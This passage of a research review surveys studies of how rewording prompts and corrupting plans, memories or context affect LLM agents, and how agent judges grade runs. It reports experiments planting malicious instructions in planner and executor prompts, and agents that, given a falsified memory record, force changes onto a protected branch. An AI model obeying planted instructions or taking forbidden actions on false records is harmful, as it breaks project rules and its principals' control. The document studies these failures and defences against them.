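*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) comes closer to measuring sensitivity to wording, and also compares the same models with and without tools. Six open models answered questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, with each question worded in five ways. The models could call programs by writing a line of text. For molecules and graphs, a program returned the answer, so the model only had to call it and read the result.

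For one question, Qwen3 8B had to say how many heavy atoms a molecule contains. Under four wordings of the prompt, it called an atom-counting program and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself instead of calling the program and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the program's output in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings, so its earlier error came from not calling the program.

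The effect on accuracy follows from a simple identity:

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy when it calls one, and a₀ is its accuracy when it doesn't. On molecules, a₁ was at least 0.97 for every model, and c for Qwen3 8B varied by 43 percentage points between wordings. With an a₁ of 0.98 and an assumed a₀ of 0.50, a fall in c from 1.00 to 0.57 lowers accuracy from 98% to about 77%.

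Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly report the spread between two models, meaning how much the gap in their accuracy changes with the wording. On molecules, tools widened the spread in 37 of 60 comparisons with the same models reasoning without tools, and narrowed it in two. The median increase was 12 percentage points on molecules and 3 on graphs. With tools, rewording changed which model did better on molecules in four of the 15 pairs, but it did so in none without tools. Reruns changed the spreads much less than adding tools did, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the increase.

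This is the best evidence so far that adding a component can make a system more sensitive to wording. It also shows that the effect depends heavily on how the developer connects the component. For three of the models, a second description of the same tools brought the average calling rate to at least 94% and removed the detected widening on molecules, but a third description didn't. Replacing the plain-text calls with the models' built-in format for tool calls also removed the widening on molecules, though some remained on graphs and tables. So the text of one prompt changed how much the wording of another mattered, the kind of interaction Wang and colleagues had conjectured in their survey.

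Some of the wordings may also differ in meaning. The wording that reduced tool calls most in the molecule, graph and music tasks included a request for the answer alone, which could reasonably be interpreted as a reason not to write a tool call. Removing that request cut the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's calling rate on graphs from 69 points to 9. For Qwen3 8B and Phi-4, the request explained only a small part of the variation, and no single wording was worst for every model.

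The systems had no planning or memory component, and the models were small by current standards. Within the Qwen3 series, models with at least 14 billion parameters called the tools under almost every wording. But an older 72-billion-parameter model varied more across wordings than any other model, so larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to wording.

### What agents do with bad information

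Xu and colleagues traced several failures step by step. In one, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct calculation is

(buyer's multiple − acquisition multiple) × target's earnings = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

in millions of dollars. The edit deleted the buyer's multiple from a plan sketched in the earlier conversation, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, dismissed the user's reference to the buyer's multiple as irrelevant, and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097. That is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds.

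In another case, the agent had to decide whether a company needed to make an extra regulatory filing. The corrupted context pointed the agent to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. It read a draft legal memo, never opened the final version and gave the wrong answer. In both cases, the stored plan narrowed the search, and the agent never looked at the material that would have exposed the mistake.

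The researchers examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after an edit but had succeeded on the clean task. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it expressed passing doubts. In the remaining run, it identified a problem, decided it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward.

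The sample leaves out runs in which the agent recovered, so these figures don't mean that agents overlook bad inputs 90% of the time. Some of the 30 failures may also be due to chance, since nobody reran the clean tasks. Xu and colleagues say the sample includes every such failure, but only ten came from APEX-Agents. Ten failures can lower an average over 300 runs by about 3 points, and this model's score fell by 41. Lost partial credit might account for the rest, in which case the audit covers very little of the model's largest loss.

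Edits can also increase the number of tokens an agent uses when it succeeds. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after an edit, but the median barely changed. Most runs used about as many tokens as before, while a few fell into long loops of trial and error.

The blog post *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which five coding models received either a correct or a deliberately wrong diagnosis of a fault. GPT-5-Codex solved 450 problems in both conditions, another 68 only with the correct diagnosis, and 9 only with the wrong one. Those 9 roughly indicate how often outcomes change by chance, so the wrong diagnosis probably caused most of the 68 failures. The account is secondhand, but the pattern agrees with the audit in that the models often followed a wrong instruction when they could have solved the problem without it.

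### Worked examples in ReAct prompts

Early agents depended heavily on examples. A typical ReAct prompt contained two solved tasks, and the model continued in the same style. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed these examples but not the task. They used AlfWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and moves household objects. GPT-3.5 attempted 134 tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus attempted 60.

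| Model | Original examples | Synonyms in the examples | Examples of a different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 47.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 6.6% |

Success collapses for every model in the right-hand column. That edit changes the information in the prompt, because it replaces a demonstration of the required task with one of a different task. The drop can be large even when the two tasks are similar. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success fell from 52% to 9%.

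The synonym test is closer to a rewording, and Verma and colleagues read it as evidence of severe brittleness. The results support that reading for only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went from about 37 solved tasks to 2. Claude 3 Opus lost four tasks out of 60, GPT-4 lost six, and GPT-3.5 Instruct gained a few. The game also kept its original vocabulary, so a model that copied "cupboard" from an example would name an object that the game didn't recognize. A few of the replacements, such as "oven" for "microwave", weren't synonyms.

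In a less prominent test that bears more directly on planning, the researchers reversed the order in which the examples' thoughts listed the subtasks, without changing the information. Success rates changed by at most 7 percentage points in either direction, which is no more than four tasks for the models that attempted 60. Rearranging the text that guided the plan therefore had no clear effect in this test.

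These models are several generations old. A later study, *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), describes an automatic search for ways to rename the symbols in a planning problem so that even strong LLM planners fail, although conventional solvers give the same solution whatever the names. Because the search looks for the most damaging names, it measures the worst case and provides little evidence about ordinary rewording. Familiar names also help a language model guess what an object does, so replacing them with arbitrary ones removes a useful clue even when the formal problem is unchanged.

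### Weak planners and weak executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the planner with the executor on 84 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. The planner could inspect the environment and wrote a structured plan, which the executor carried out by calling tools. The researchers assigned stronger and weaker models to the two roles in different combinations and ran each combination five times. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

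| Stronger and weaker model | Both strong | Weak executor | Weak planner | Both weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner hurts performance more than a weak executor. This is clearly true of the GPT models, where a weak planner lowered the score by more than 21 points and a weak executor didn't lower it at all. With Gemini, both lowered the score, the planner only somewhat more. With DeepSeek, the differences are within the margin of error, perhaps because the two DeepSeek models are about equally good at these tasks.

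The design also makes the experiment more likely to reach this conclusion. The executor's prompt requires it to carry out the steps exactly in the given order, without skipping any, which leaves it little room to correct a bad plan. The refund agent's action component has more room to do so because it also receives the shop's rules.

In this system, memory is a record of earlier steps in the same task. Giving the planner memory raised completion by 11 to 34 points compared with no memory. The benefit to the executor is less clear. In the first version of their paper, Dong and colleagues concluded that executor memory made no difference to performance on ordinary tasks, but in the published version they credit it with marginal improvements. Yet with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, completion was 57.5% when only the planner had memory, 67.6% when each had its own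 and 79.6% when they shared one. No condition gave memory to the executor alone, so the comparison between planner and executor memory isn't symmetrical.

Deliberately harmful edits give a worst case. The GPT system carried out the harmful action in 84% of runs when the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the planner's standing prompt, and in 71% when they planted it in the executor's. The Gemini system did so in 85% of runs in either case. Edits written to take over an agent can evidently succeed through either component, but because they introduce a new goal, their success rates don't predict the effect of an innocent rewording.

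*Alpha* (2026) isolates the effect of the plan more clearly, in a robotics experiment that compares an LLM agent with a scripted planner on object-handling tasks under several kinds of fault. In the 60 matched pairs of runs without corrupted plans, both succeeded in 33 and both failed in 27. In the 15 pairs with corrupted planner output, the totals imply that the scripted planner succeeded every time and the LLM agent never did. A bad plan can make a task fail when no later step corrects it, even if the planner otherwise performs as well as a fixed script.

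### Planners with altered observations

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tried to separate changes in phrasing from changes in information. Their planners drove a simulated car on a highway, choosing at each moment to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. One set of edits reordered the details in the prompt, removed worked examples or switched between cautious and aggressive driving instructions. The other removed sensor readings or added noise to them.

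With two driving styles, 15 ways to keep at least one of four sensors, and a choice of whether to include examples, noise and reordering, there are 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 versions of the prompt for every traffic situation. Testing them all is expensive, so the researchers used a search that concentrates on edits that make the planner's choices more erratic. They measured this partly by entropy:

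H = −Σ (Cₐ/N) log(Cₐ/N)

N is the number of planner decisions sampled, and Cₐ is how often the planner chooses action a. If all five samples are "slow down", H is 0, and it rises as the choices spread across more actions. H measures how much the planner's decisions vary between runs of the same prompt, which is useful because a rewording can make a planner less predictable without changing its most common choice.

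In an initial test with four small open models, both sets of edits led to undesirable driving decisions. DeepSeek-R1 14B changed its actions less often than Llama 3.2 3B, and the aggressive instructions made every model except Qwen3 8B drive faster. The division between phrasing and information is loose, because an instruction to drive aggressively asks for different behavior and removing examples removes information. Of the edits in the first set, only reordering clearly preserves meaning. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changed actions would have appeared without any edit.

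### Sensitive or consequential

The effect of rewording a component's prompt is roughly how often the rewording changes the component's output in substance, multiplied by how often such a change alters the final result. Suppose rewording the planner's instructions changes the plan in 5% of the refund agent's runs, and 60% of those runs end differently. Suppose also that rewording the action component's instructions changes its choices in 20% of runs, but the agent usually recovers and only 15% of those runs end differently. Both rewordings change the outcome in 3% of runs, because the planner's output changes a quarter as often but each change is four times as likely to affect the result.

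The comparisons of weak planners, corrupted plans and planted instructions show that a bad plan often does more harm than a bad step, at least when the executor must follow the plan closely. They don't show that a planner's output changes more easily when someone rewords its prompt. Few results address that question. Reversing the order of the subtasks in ReAct's examples had no clear effect, and the clearest sensitivity to wording appeared in the decision to call a tool, in systems without a planner.

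Planning therefore matters more than execution in some systems, but nobody has shown that it is more sensitive to rewording. Researchers could settle this with a system like PEAR's by rewording the planner's and the executor's instructions to the same extent, repeating every run, and recording separately whether the plan or the tool calls changed and whether the task still succeeded.

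## Experiments that change what the agent remembers

An agent's memory can go wrong at four stages: writing, storage, retrieval and use. In the refund agent, the memory component might have written the March note about Dana's lamp differently, a later update might garble it, the search might miss it, or the planning component might rely on it too much. Researchers have run experiments on all four stages. Most change the content of a memory, so they measure the harm from false or missing information. Only a few keep the content and change the wording or layout.

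### Writing

Some agents write lessons for themselves after each task and read them before later ones. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran two such designs on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful runs into step-by-step procedures and places all of them in the prompt. ReasoningBank draws broader insights from successes and failures, then retrieves the most relevant ones. Both used GPT-5 mini, and each setup ran three times. The memory component also received the true outcome of each task, which is better feedback than it would usually have.

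The spread between runs was larger with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, smaller in five and the same in two. The comparisons covered two memory designs, each tested on 12 groups of tasks. On tasks from the software site GitLab, for example, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

The count of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks because three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. Both designs in each group are also compared with the same baseline estimate, so an unusually low one makes both look more variable. Averaging the published variances over all 12 groups gives a steadier comparison, in which the variance between runs was about 2.9 times the baseline with ReasoningBank and 1.7 times with Agent Workflow Memory. The first increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be.

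Ye and colleagues traced one likely cause in map tasks. The map site sometimes failed to load in time, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right, and the memory component saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent later retrieved the lesson and used the formula instead of the site's route finder. A reworded prompt could start the same process just as easily, but the experiment didn't test this.

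The order of the tasks also mattered. By default, agents attempt the tasks in numerical order, which tends to put easy ones first. In that order, ReasoningBank raised average success on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In two shuffled orders, it lowered success by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling changed the notes the agent had when it reached each task, but not the text of the task. This result therefore concerns the content of the notes, and a test on one sequence of requests may not predict how the agent handles the same requests in another order.

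Ye and colleagues read the notes and found advice that the agent couldn't follow. ReasoningBank's memory-writing prompt called for useful insights but didn't mention that the agent could only use a browser, so the notes recommended programming interfaces the agent couldn't call. They also recommended asking the user for confirmation. There was no user to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

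The researchers then gave the memory component the grading rubric for each finished task, error messages from the web pages, and a more specific memory-writing prompt. The new prompt asked for navigation tips and forbade advice about programming interfaces or user confirmation. Together, these changes raised success from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the six-point loss between the default and shuffled orders, but the agent still did worse with memory than without it.

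### Storage

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed a single record in the memory of a coding agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the task, workspace and other records the same, to test how much one record can matter. For example, one record states whether a project branch is protected. If it wrongly lists the branch as unprotected, the agent may force its own version onto the branch, which the project's rules prohibit. In 25 of the 150 cases, the correct outcome is to stop without acting.

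| Target record | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Falsifying one record cut the success rate by more than half. Removing the false record prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to raise the success rate, because the agent still lacked a fact it needed. The record matters a great deal in these cases. The refund agent can return Dana's $48 without the March note, so falsifying or deleting that note should usually do less harm.

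*MemDoctor* describes an experiment that followed errors through later memory updates. The system tested only answered questions about long conversations that included images. The researchers chose questions it had answered correctly and planted a false value in the records behind each answer. They then let the memory component keep merging and rewriting records until the conversation ended. The false value was still in memory at the end in 80% of cases, and the system now got 45% of the questions wrong. When the researchers only reordered the sentences in the same records, as a control, it got 2% wrong. The false values therefore raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, compared with 25 when the researchers deleted the fact instead.

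False values raised failures by 68 points when no other record or image supported the correct answer, but by only 10 points when one did. Similarly, a false delivery date in the refund agent's notes does little harm if the action component checks the date by looking up Dana's order in the shop's software, but much more if it relies on the note.

An error can also persist outside memory. If the agent wrongly tells Dana that her kettle is too old for a refund, her next message may be "How do I appeal?" instead of another request for the money. The conversation then continues from the mistake even if the memory component never recorded it. To separate the two routes, *When Errors Become Memories* compares four versions of each conversation. The wrong answer reaches the memory component, the simulated user's next question, both or neither. If Y is the share of conversations in which the error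 later appears, then:

- effect through memory = Y(memory only) − Y(neither)
- effect through questions = Y(questions only) − Y(neither)
- interaction = Y(both) − Y(memory only) − Y(questions only) + Y(neither)

The experiment used two models with 7 billion parameters and followed each error for 12 turns. When the error entered by both routes, its rate in the next answer was 58 percentage points higher than in the clean version for one model and 64 points higher for the other. By the twelfth turn, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory than in ordinary answers, and a direct question about the fact could still elicit it. The interaction between the routes was mostly negative or close to zero, so their effects overlapped instead of compounding.

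The design of the memory also affected how long an error lasted. In a version that rewrote a running summary after every turn, the error gradually disappeared. It remained in a version that stored each exchange as a separate entry. Repeated rewriting can corrupt true notes, but it can also remove false ones.

### Retrieval

Even if a stored note is correct and never changes, the wording of a request can determine whether the agent sees it. Rewording a request can shift search scores only slightly and still change which notes enter the prompt. Suppose the refund agent retrieves only one note. With "Can I get my money back?", the lamp note scores 0.62 and a note about Dana's address scores 0.60. With "I'd like a refund", the scores are 0.59 and 0.61, so the planning component receives the address instead of the lamp precedent.

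Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for failures of this kind in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* by fuzzing, a testing method that generates many variations of an input and then further varies those that produce new behavior. For example, they reworded "What are Melanie's pets' names?" as "What are the names of Melanie's pets?" The answer is in memory, so a system fails the test if it answers the reworded question incorrectly or no longer retrieves the supporting record.

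Researchers tested four memory systems on questions about long conversations. With 8,000 test executions per system, they found an average of 45 to 73 distinct failures, depending on the system. When they changed the questions but not the memory, they found 33 to 57. These totals don't show how many failures came from rewording, because some of the changed questions ask about a different fact or about something that isn't in memory. Leaving paraphrases out of the search for failures lowered the number found, which suggests that paraphrases caused some of them.

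The counts can't be converted into a failure rate either, because the search concentrates on inputs that make the system behave in new ways and counts each distinct failure only once. The study also compares one run of the original question with one run of the variation, so chance may account for some of the differences. It supports the claim that rewording can make an agent lose a correct memory, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal use.

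MemDoctor gives some idea of how much accuracy drops when retrieval misses necessary records. For 289 questions that the system had answered correctly, the researchers pushed those records just below the cutoff for retrieval. The system then got 45% of the questions wrong, even though other records sometimes held the same fact and it fetched more records when its answer cited no evidence. Irrelevant records did much less damage. When the researchers added two, the system got 8% wrong, whether or not the added records resembled the question.

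If these figures applied to the refund agent and a rewording made it miss a necessary note in 4% of requests, a little under 2% of requests would go wrong as a result.

### Use

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents short pieces of written advice as memories and varied when the agents could read them. The advice was helpful, wrong but plausible, or meant for an unrelated task on the same site. The agent read it at the first step only (early), at every step (persistent), or only after its first few actions (late). The researchers also ran each task without memory. The models always chose the most likely token, to minimize random differences between runs.

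On 77 WebArena tasks, persistent wrong advice hurt all five models, by up to 20.8 percentage points. It hurt the worst affected model, Qwen3.5 27B, significantly more than the same advice given only at the first step. Advice given late had little effect, probably because these runs typically lasted only seven steps and the agent had already settled on an approach.

These 77 tasks probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers chose them for their sensitivity to memory in early tests with two Qwen models. The researchers therefore built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 longer tasks in which each goal has a plausible wrong route. The table shows each model's success rate without memory and how many percentage points it rose or fell with persistent advice.

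| Model | No memory | Helpful advice | Wrong advice | Unrelated advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

Unrelated advice had almost no effect, so the damage came from the content of the wrong advice, not the extra text. In WebArena runs by the two Qwen models, agents that left their usual path because of wrong advice returned to it only 7% to 15% of the time. Corrupted context had a similar effect in some of the AgentPerturb failures.

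Chen, Bai and Yuille emphasize that stronger agents lose more points when given wrong advice, but those agents also have more points to lose. On WebArena, they found that models followed the wrong advice at the first step about equally often, in 63% to 72% of tasks. On MemTrapBench, wrong advice eliminated 79% to 94% of each model's successes, and the proportion was lowest for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the four. These results don't show that stronger models are more likely to follow wrong advice.

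These experiments show that an agent can follow a bad memory even when the web page in front of it offers a correct route. But ordinary memories are less dangerous than advice written to mislead. When a memory system generated its own notes on 684 WebArena tasks, success fell by 1.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and rose by 1.7 points for the larger one.

### Changing the wording but not the content

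Two of these studies include a test that changes how the memory is presented but not its content. In its control condition, MemDoctor reordered the sentences of the stored records, and the system then got 2% to 3% of the questions wrong. This figure probably overstates the effect of reordering, because MemDoctor selected questions that the system had answered correctly the first time, and it would have got some of them wrong on a rerun without any reordering.

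In the other test, Chen, Bai and Yuille moved the wrong advice from the system prompt to the bottom of each page description. The damage changed by no more than 0.5 percentage points for any of the three models. These averages could hide gains and losses on individual tasks, but they give no sign that a memory's position matters much.

Both results suggest that agents are much less sensitive to the presentation of a memory than to its content. However, the edits were mild, and neither study paraphrased the notes. Paraphrasing might also have effects that these tests can't detect, such as making a note harder to find or causing the memory component to derive a broader lesson from it.

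Direct tests of rewording a memory component's own instructions are even rarer, and no study in this section includes one. Ye and colleagues' revised prompt comes closest, but it added new facts about the component's environment. Its success shows that better information leads to better notes, but not whether two equally informative instructions would produce different notes.

To test whether rewording the memory component's instruction affects later tasks, researchers could have the component write notes on the same recorded runs under the original instruction and a paraphrase, then give agents the same later tasks with each set of notes. They would need several sets of notes from each instruction to measure the variation between reruns, because the component may write different notes each time.

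### Where memory helps

Memory can also keep an agent from losing track of what it has learned. During a long task, an agent may find that a command fails, then try almost the same command an hour later. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent to prevent this. The second agent keeps notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, and at fixed intervals it decides whether to send the acting agent a short reminder.

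With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench. Part of this gain may come from the stronger model's help. When Opus 4.6 wrote its own reminders, it gained only 2.4 and 2.5 points.

In further comparisons, selective reminders worked better than constant reminders, letting the acting agent see all the notes, ordinary retrieval, and general advice. Selective reminders may also reduce prompt sensitivity, since a poorly worded note can't affect a prompt that doesn't contain it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by rewording the notes.

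*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits and the harm of memory in software work. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first solved earlier tasks from a project while a memory system recorded notes, and then attempted a new task from the same project. One experiment used 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three runs without memory. The agent solved 35.3% of them in new runs without memory, and 40.4% with a memory system called A-Mem and a history of related tasks.

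The researchers divide this change into a rescue rate of 11.4% and a harm rate of 6.3%. Each number is hard to interpret alone, because comparing two sets of runs without memory would also produce some rescues and some harm. Those would roughly cancel out, so the net gain of 5.1 points is a more reliable measure, though it is still uncertain with so few runs.

They also report that unrelated history tends to increase harm, but the evidence from A-Mem on these tasks is weak. Its harm rate rose from 6.3% to 7.6% when the history included unrelated tasks, but it was 6.9% with the longest histories, and the margins of error overlap. The researchers attribute most of the harm to agents that reused a memory without checking whether it applied to the new task, as agents that received wrong advice did in MemTrapBench.

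### Keeping less

If stored lessons can mislead an agent, the agent may do better to keep records of what happened and write new lessons when it needs them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes this method, called Anti-Persistence. The agent stores its past runs and their outcomes. Before a new task, it retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, depending on which has worked better on similar tasks. It discards the guidance after the task.

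The researchers compared several kinds of memory using three models and three sets of tasks: household tasks in a text game, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and task set.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and records of past runs | 49.3% |
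| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Records of past runs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, every kind of memory was better on average than no memory. Stored lessons helped less than the records the agent drew them from, and adding lessons to the records lowered the average.

A more direct test compared storing the guidance with discarding it, and discarding it was better in all four cases. With Llama 4 Scout, success rose from 26.7% to 54.7% on the household tasks and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points.

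This is good evidence that stored lessons can do harm, at least with weaker models. It is less clear that the harm comes from errors in old lessons leading to errors in new ones, because the evidence for that cycle is only an association between earlier and later lessons. Discarding guidance doesn't break the cycle entirely, since a bad lesson can influence a run whose record the agent keeps. But it limits how long chance wording can directly affect the agent. If the refund agent wrote "Kettle returns usually fall outside the window" as temporary guidance, the sentence would directly affect one customer instead of every later customer with a broken kettle.

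### Repairing memories

The alternative is to keep the notes and correct them. Peng and colleagues' system, StateWise, does this before an agent takes an action with side effects. It changes or removes one record at a time and has the agent plan again, to find out which records affect the action. It then checks those records against the workspace, or asks the developer when only a person would know. After correcting any false record, it has the agent make a new plan and checks the new action.

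The agent reached a correct and safe outcome in 93.3% of cases when it started from false records, compared with 80.7% with correct records, so the extra checks must have helped beyond repairing memory. The developer in these tests was simulated, and a real one might answer less reliably.

The correction also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything except memory between tasks. When the false record stayed in memory, the agent completed 1.0% of the tasks after the first. When StateWise was allowed to repair the record during the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later ones, about as many as with a correct record from the start.

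Simpler measures were much less effective. Asking for approval before each action prevented unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of cases ended correctly, because refusing an action leaves the false record in place. When told to check the current state of the workspace, the agent did so in 105 of 150 cases, but only 42.0% of the cases ended correctly.

Repairing an error may also require changing more than the memory store. *When Errors Become Memories* tested repairs that restored the correct state shortly after an error. Restoring only the conversation removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect, restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. These are best-case results, since the error was already known and clean copies of the conversation and memory were available.

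An agent does less well when it has to find its own errors. MemDoctor, a repair system, has the model trace each fact in its answer back through memory without being told whether the answer is right. On one set of 1,711 questions, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It missed about two thirds of the false values the researchers planted. If every version of a record contains the same mistake, checking the answer against memory confirms the mistake.

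A warning in the prompt has a similar drawback. Chen, Bai and Yuille told an agent to verify the advice in its memory before acting on it. With Qwen3.5 27B on MemTrapBench, this made the agent less likely to follow advice, good or bad. It reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 percentage points, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful advice by 11.0 points.

The agent did better when it first tried each task without memory and received helpful advice only if it failed. On the 77 WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5 27B solved 50.6% this way, compared with 41.6% when it always had the advice and 40.3% when it never did. On MemTrapBench, this policy was only slightly better than always giving the advice. The policy also requires a reliable way to recognize failure and a task the agent can safely repeat. A refund meets neither condition if the first attempt has already sent Dana's $48 to someone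 else.

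## Agents used as evaluators

The experiments so far assume that someone can tell whether a run succeeded. This is often easy for the refund agent, since someone can check whether Dana got $48 back on her card. It is harder when the task is to write a program or a research report, so researchers often have a language model do the grading. An LLM judge grades in a single call, while an agent judge first gathers evidence over several steps. Both have their own prompts, so rewording a judge's prompt could change an agent's measured success even though the agent is the same.

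An agent judge may also have planning and memory components. One early agent judge performed slightly worse with them than without, which seems to support the claim that such components make agents fragile.

### An agent judge with eight components

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) graded three coding agents on 55 small AI development tasks. The tasks contain 365 requirements by the paper's count, such as saving a model's accuracy to a named file. Three experts from the research team graded every requirement separately. Pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts, and the three then debated until they reached a consensus. The agent judge's score is the share of requirements on which it agreed with that consensus.

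The original design had eight components. The graph component maps the project's files and their dependencies. Others locate the files that a requirement mentions, read them, search the code for relevant snippets, and retrieve relevant parts of the coding agent's trajectory. The ask component decides whether the requirement is satisfied. A memory component stores earlier verdicts, and a planning component chooses the next action.

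Zhuge and colleagues added the components one at a time while judging a single coding agent, OpenHands. The counts below are converted from the published percentages, which fit a total of 366 requirements better than 365.

| Component added | Agreement with consensus | Verdicts in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 65.0% | 238 |
| Graph | 76.0% | 278 |
| Read | 82.2% | 301 |
| Locate | 90.4% | 331 |
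| Search (then removed) | 86.1% | 315 |
| Retrieve | 90.2% | 330 |
| Planning | 88.5% | 324 |
| Memory | 88.0% | 322 |

The final judge had neither planning nor memory. Zhuge and colleagues suggest that unstable plans led the judge to collect inconsistent evidence. They offer two explanations for the problems with memory. In the main text, they attribute them to chains of errors, in which one wrong verdict leads to the next. In the appendix, they suspect that a correct "satisfied" verdict made the judge too lenient about related requirements. If the first explanation is right, wrong verdicts should tend to follow other wrong verdicts, whereas under the second, wrong "satisfied" verdicts should tend to follow correct ones. The published results don't test either prediction.

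Agreement dropped slightly, by six requirements with planning and by another two with memory. It is unclear whether planning was still in place when the researchers added memory. If they had already removed it, as they did with search, memory lowered agreement by eight requirements.

A net loss of six correct verdicts may or may not be due to chance, depending on how many verdicts changed in each direction. If planning made six correct verdicts wrong and corrected none, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it made ten wrong and corrected four, the figure would be about 18%. A net loss of two is too small to distinguish from chance, whatever the split.

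An ablation also differs from a prompt edit because it changes the judge's information. The memory component adds a list of past verdicts to the prompt about the next requirement, and the planning component changes which evidence the judge collects. The results therefore don't show how the judge would respond to a reworded instruction. In the same table, graph, read and locate raise agreement by 93 requirements in total, although each added text that could have contained errors.

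Two years later, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites this ablation as a cautionary example, with limited benefit from memory and possible error propagation. The survey adds no new test of this judge's memory, so error propagation remains only a possibility. It also observes that most agent judges keep only a short record within one evaluation, and few carry lessons from case to case. Only a minority of current designs therefore risk spreading errors across cases.

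### Tools help more than extra reasoning

Zhuge and colleagues' agent judge, which had access to the coding agents' trajectories, agreed with the experts on 87% to 92% of requirements, depending on the coding agent. An LLM judge with the same access agreed on 69% to 72%. Agreement rates can be misleading when most requirements are unmet. Without the trajectories, the LLM judge agreed with the experts on 84% of requirements for MetaGPT, the weakest coding agent, but a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed on 78%.

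Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, made a broader comparison, with 155 tasks and 516 trajectories in web search, file and database work, and office software. They restored the files, databases or programs to the state in which each agent had left them, so that the judge could inspect the result. Their measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passes. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. This brought the two cheaper models roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest LLM judge in the test, which scored 75.1 without tools. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools.

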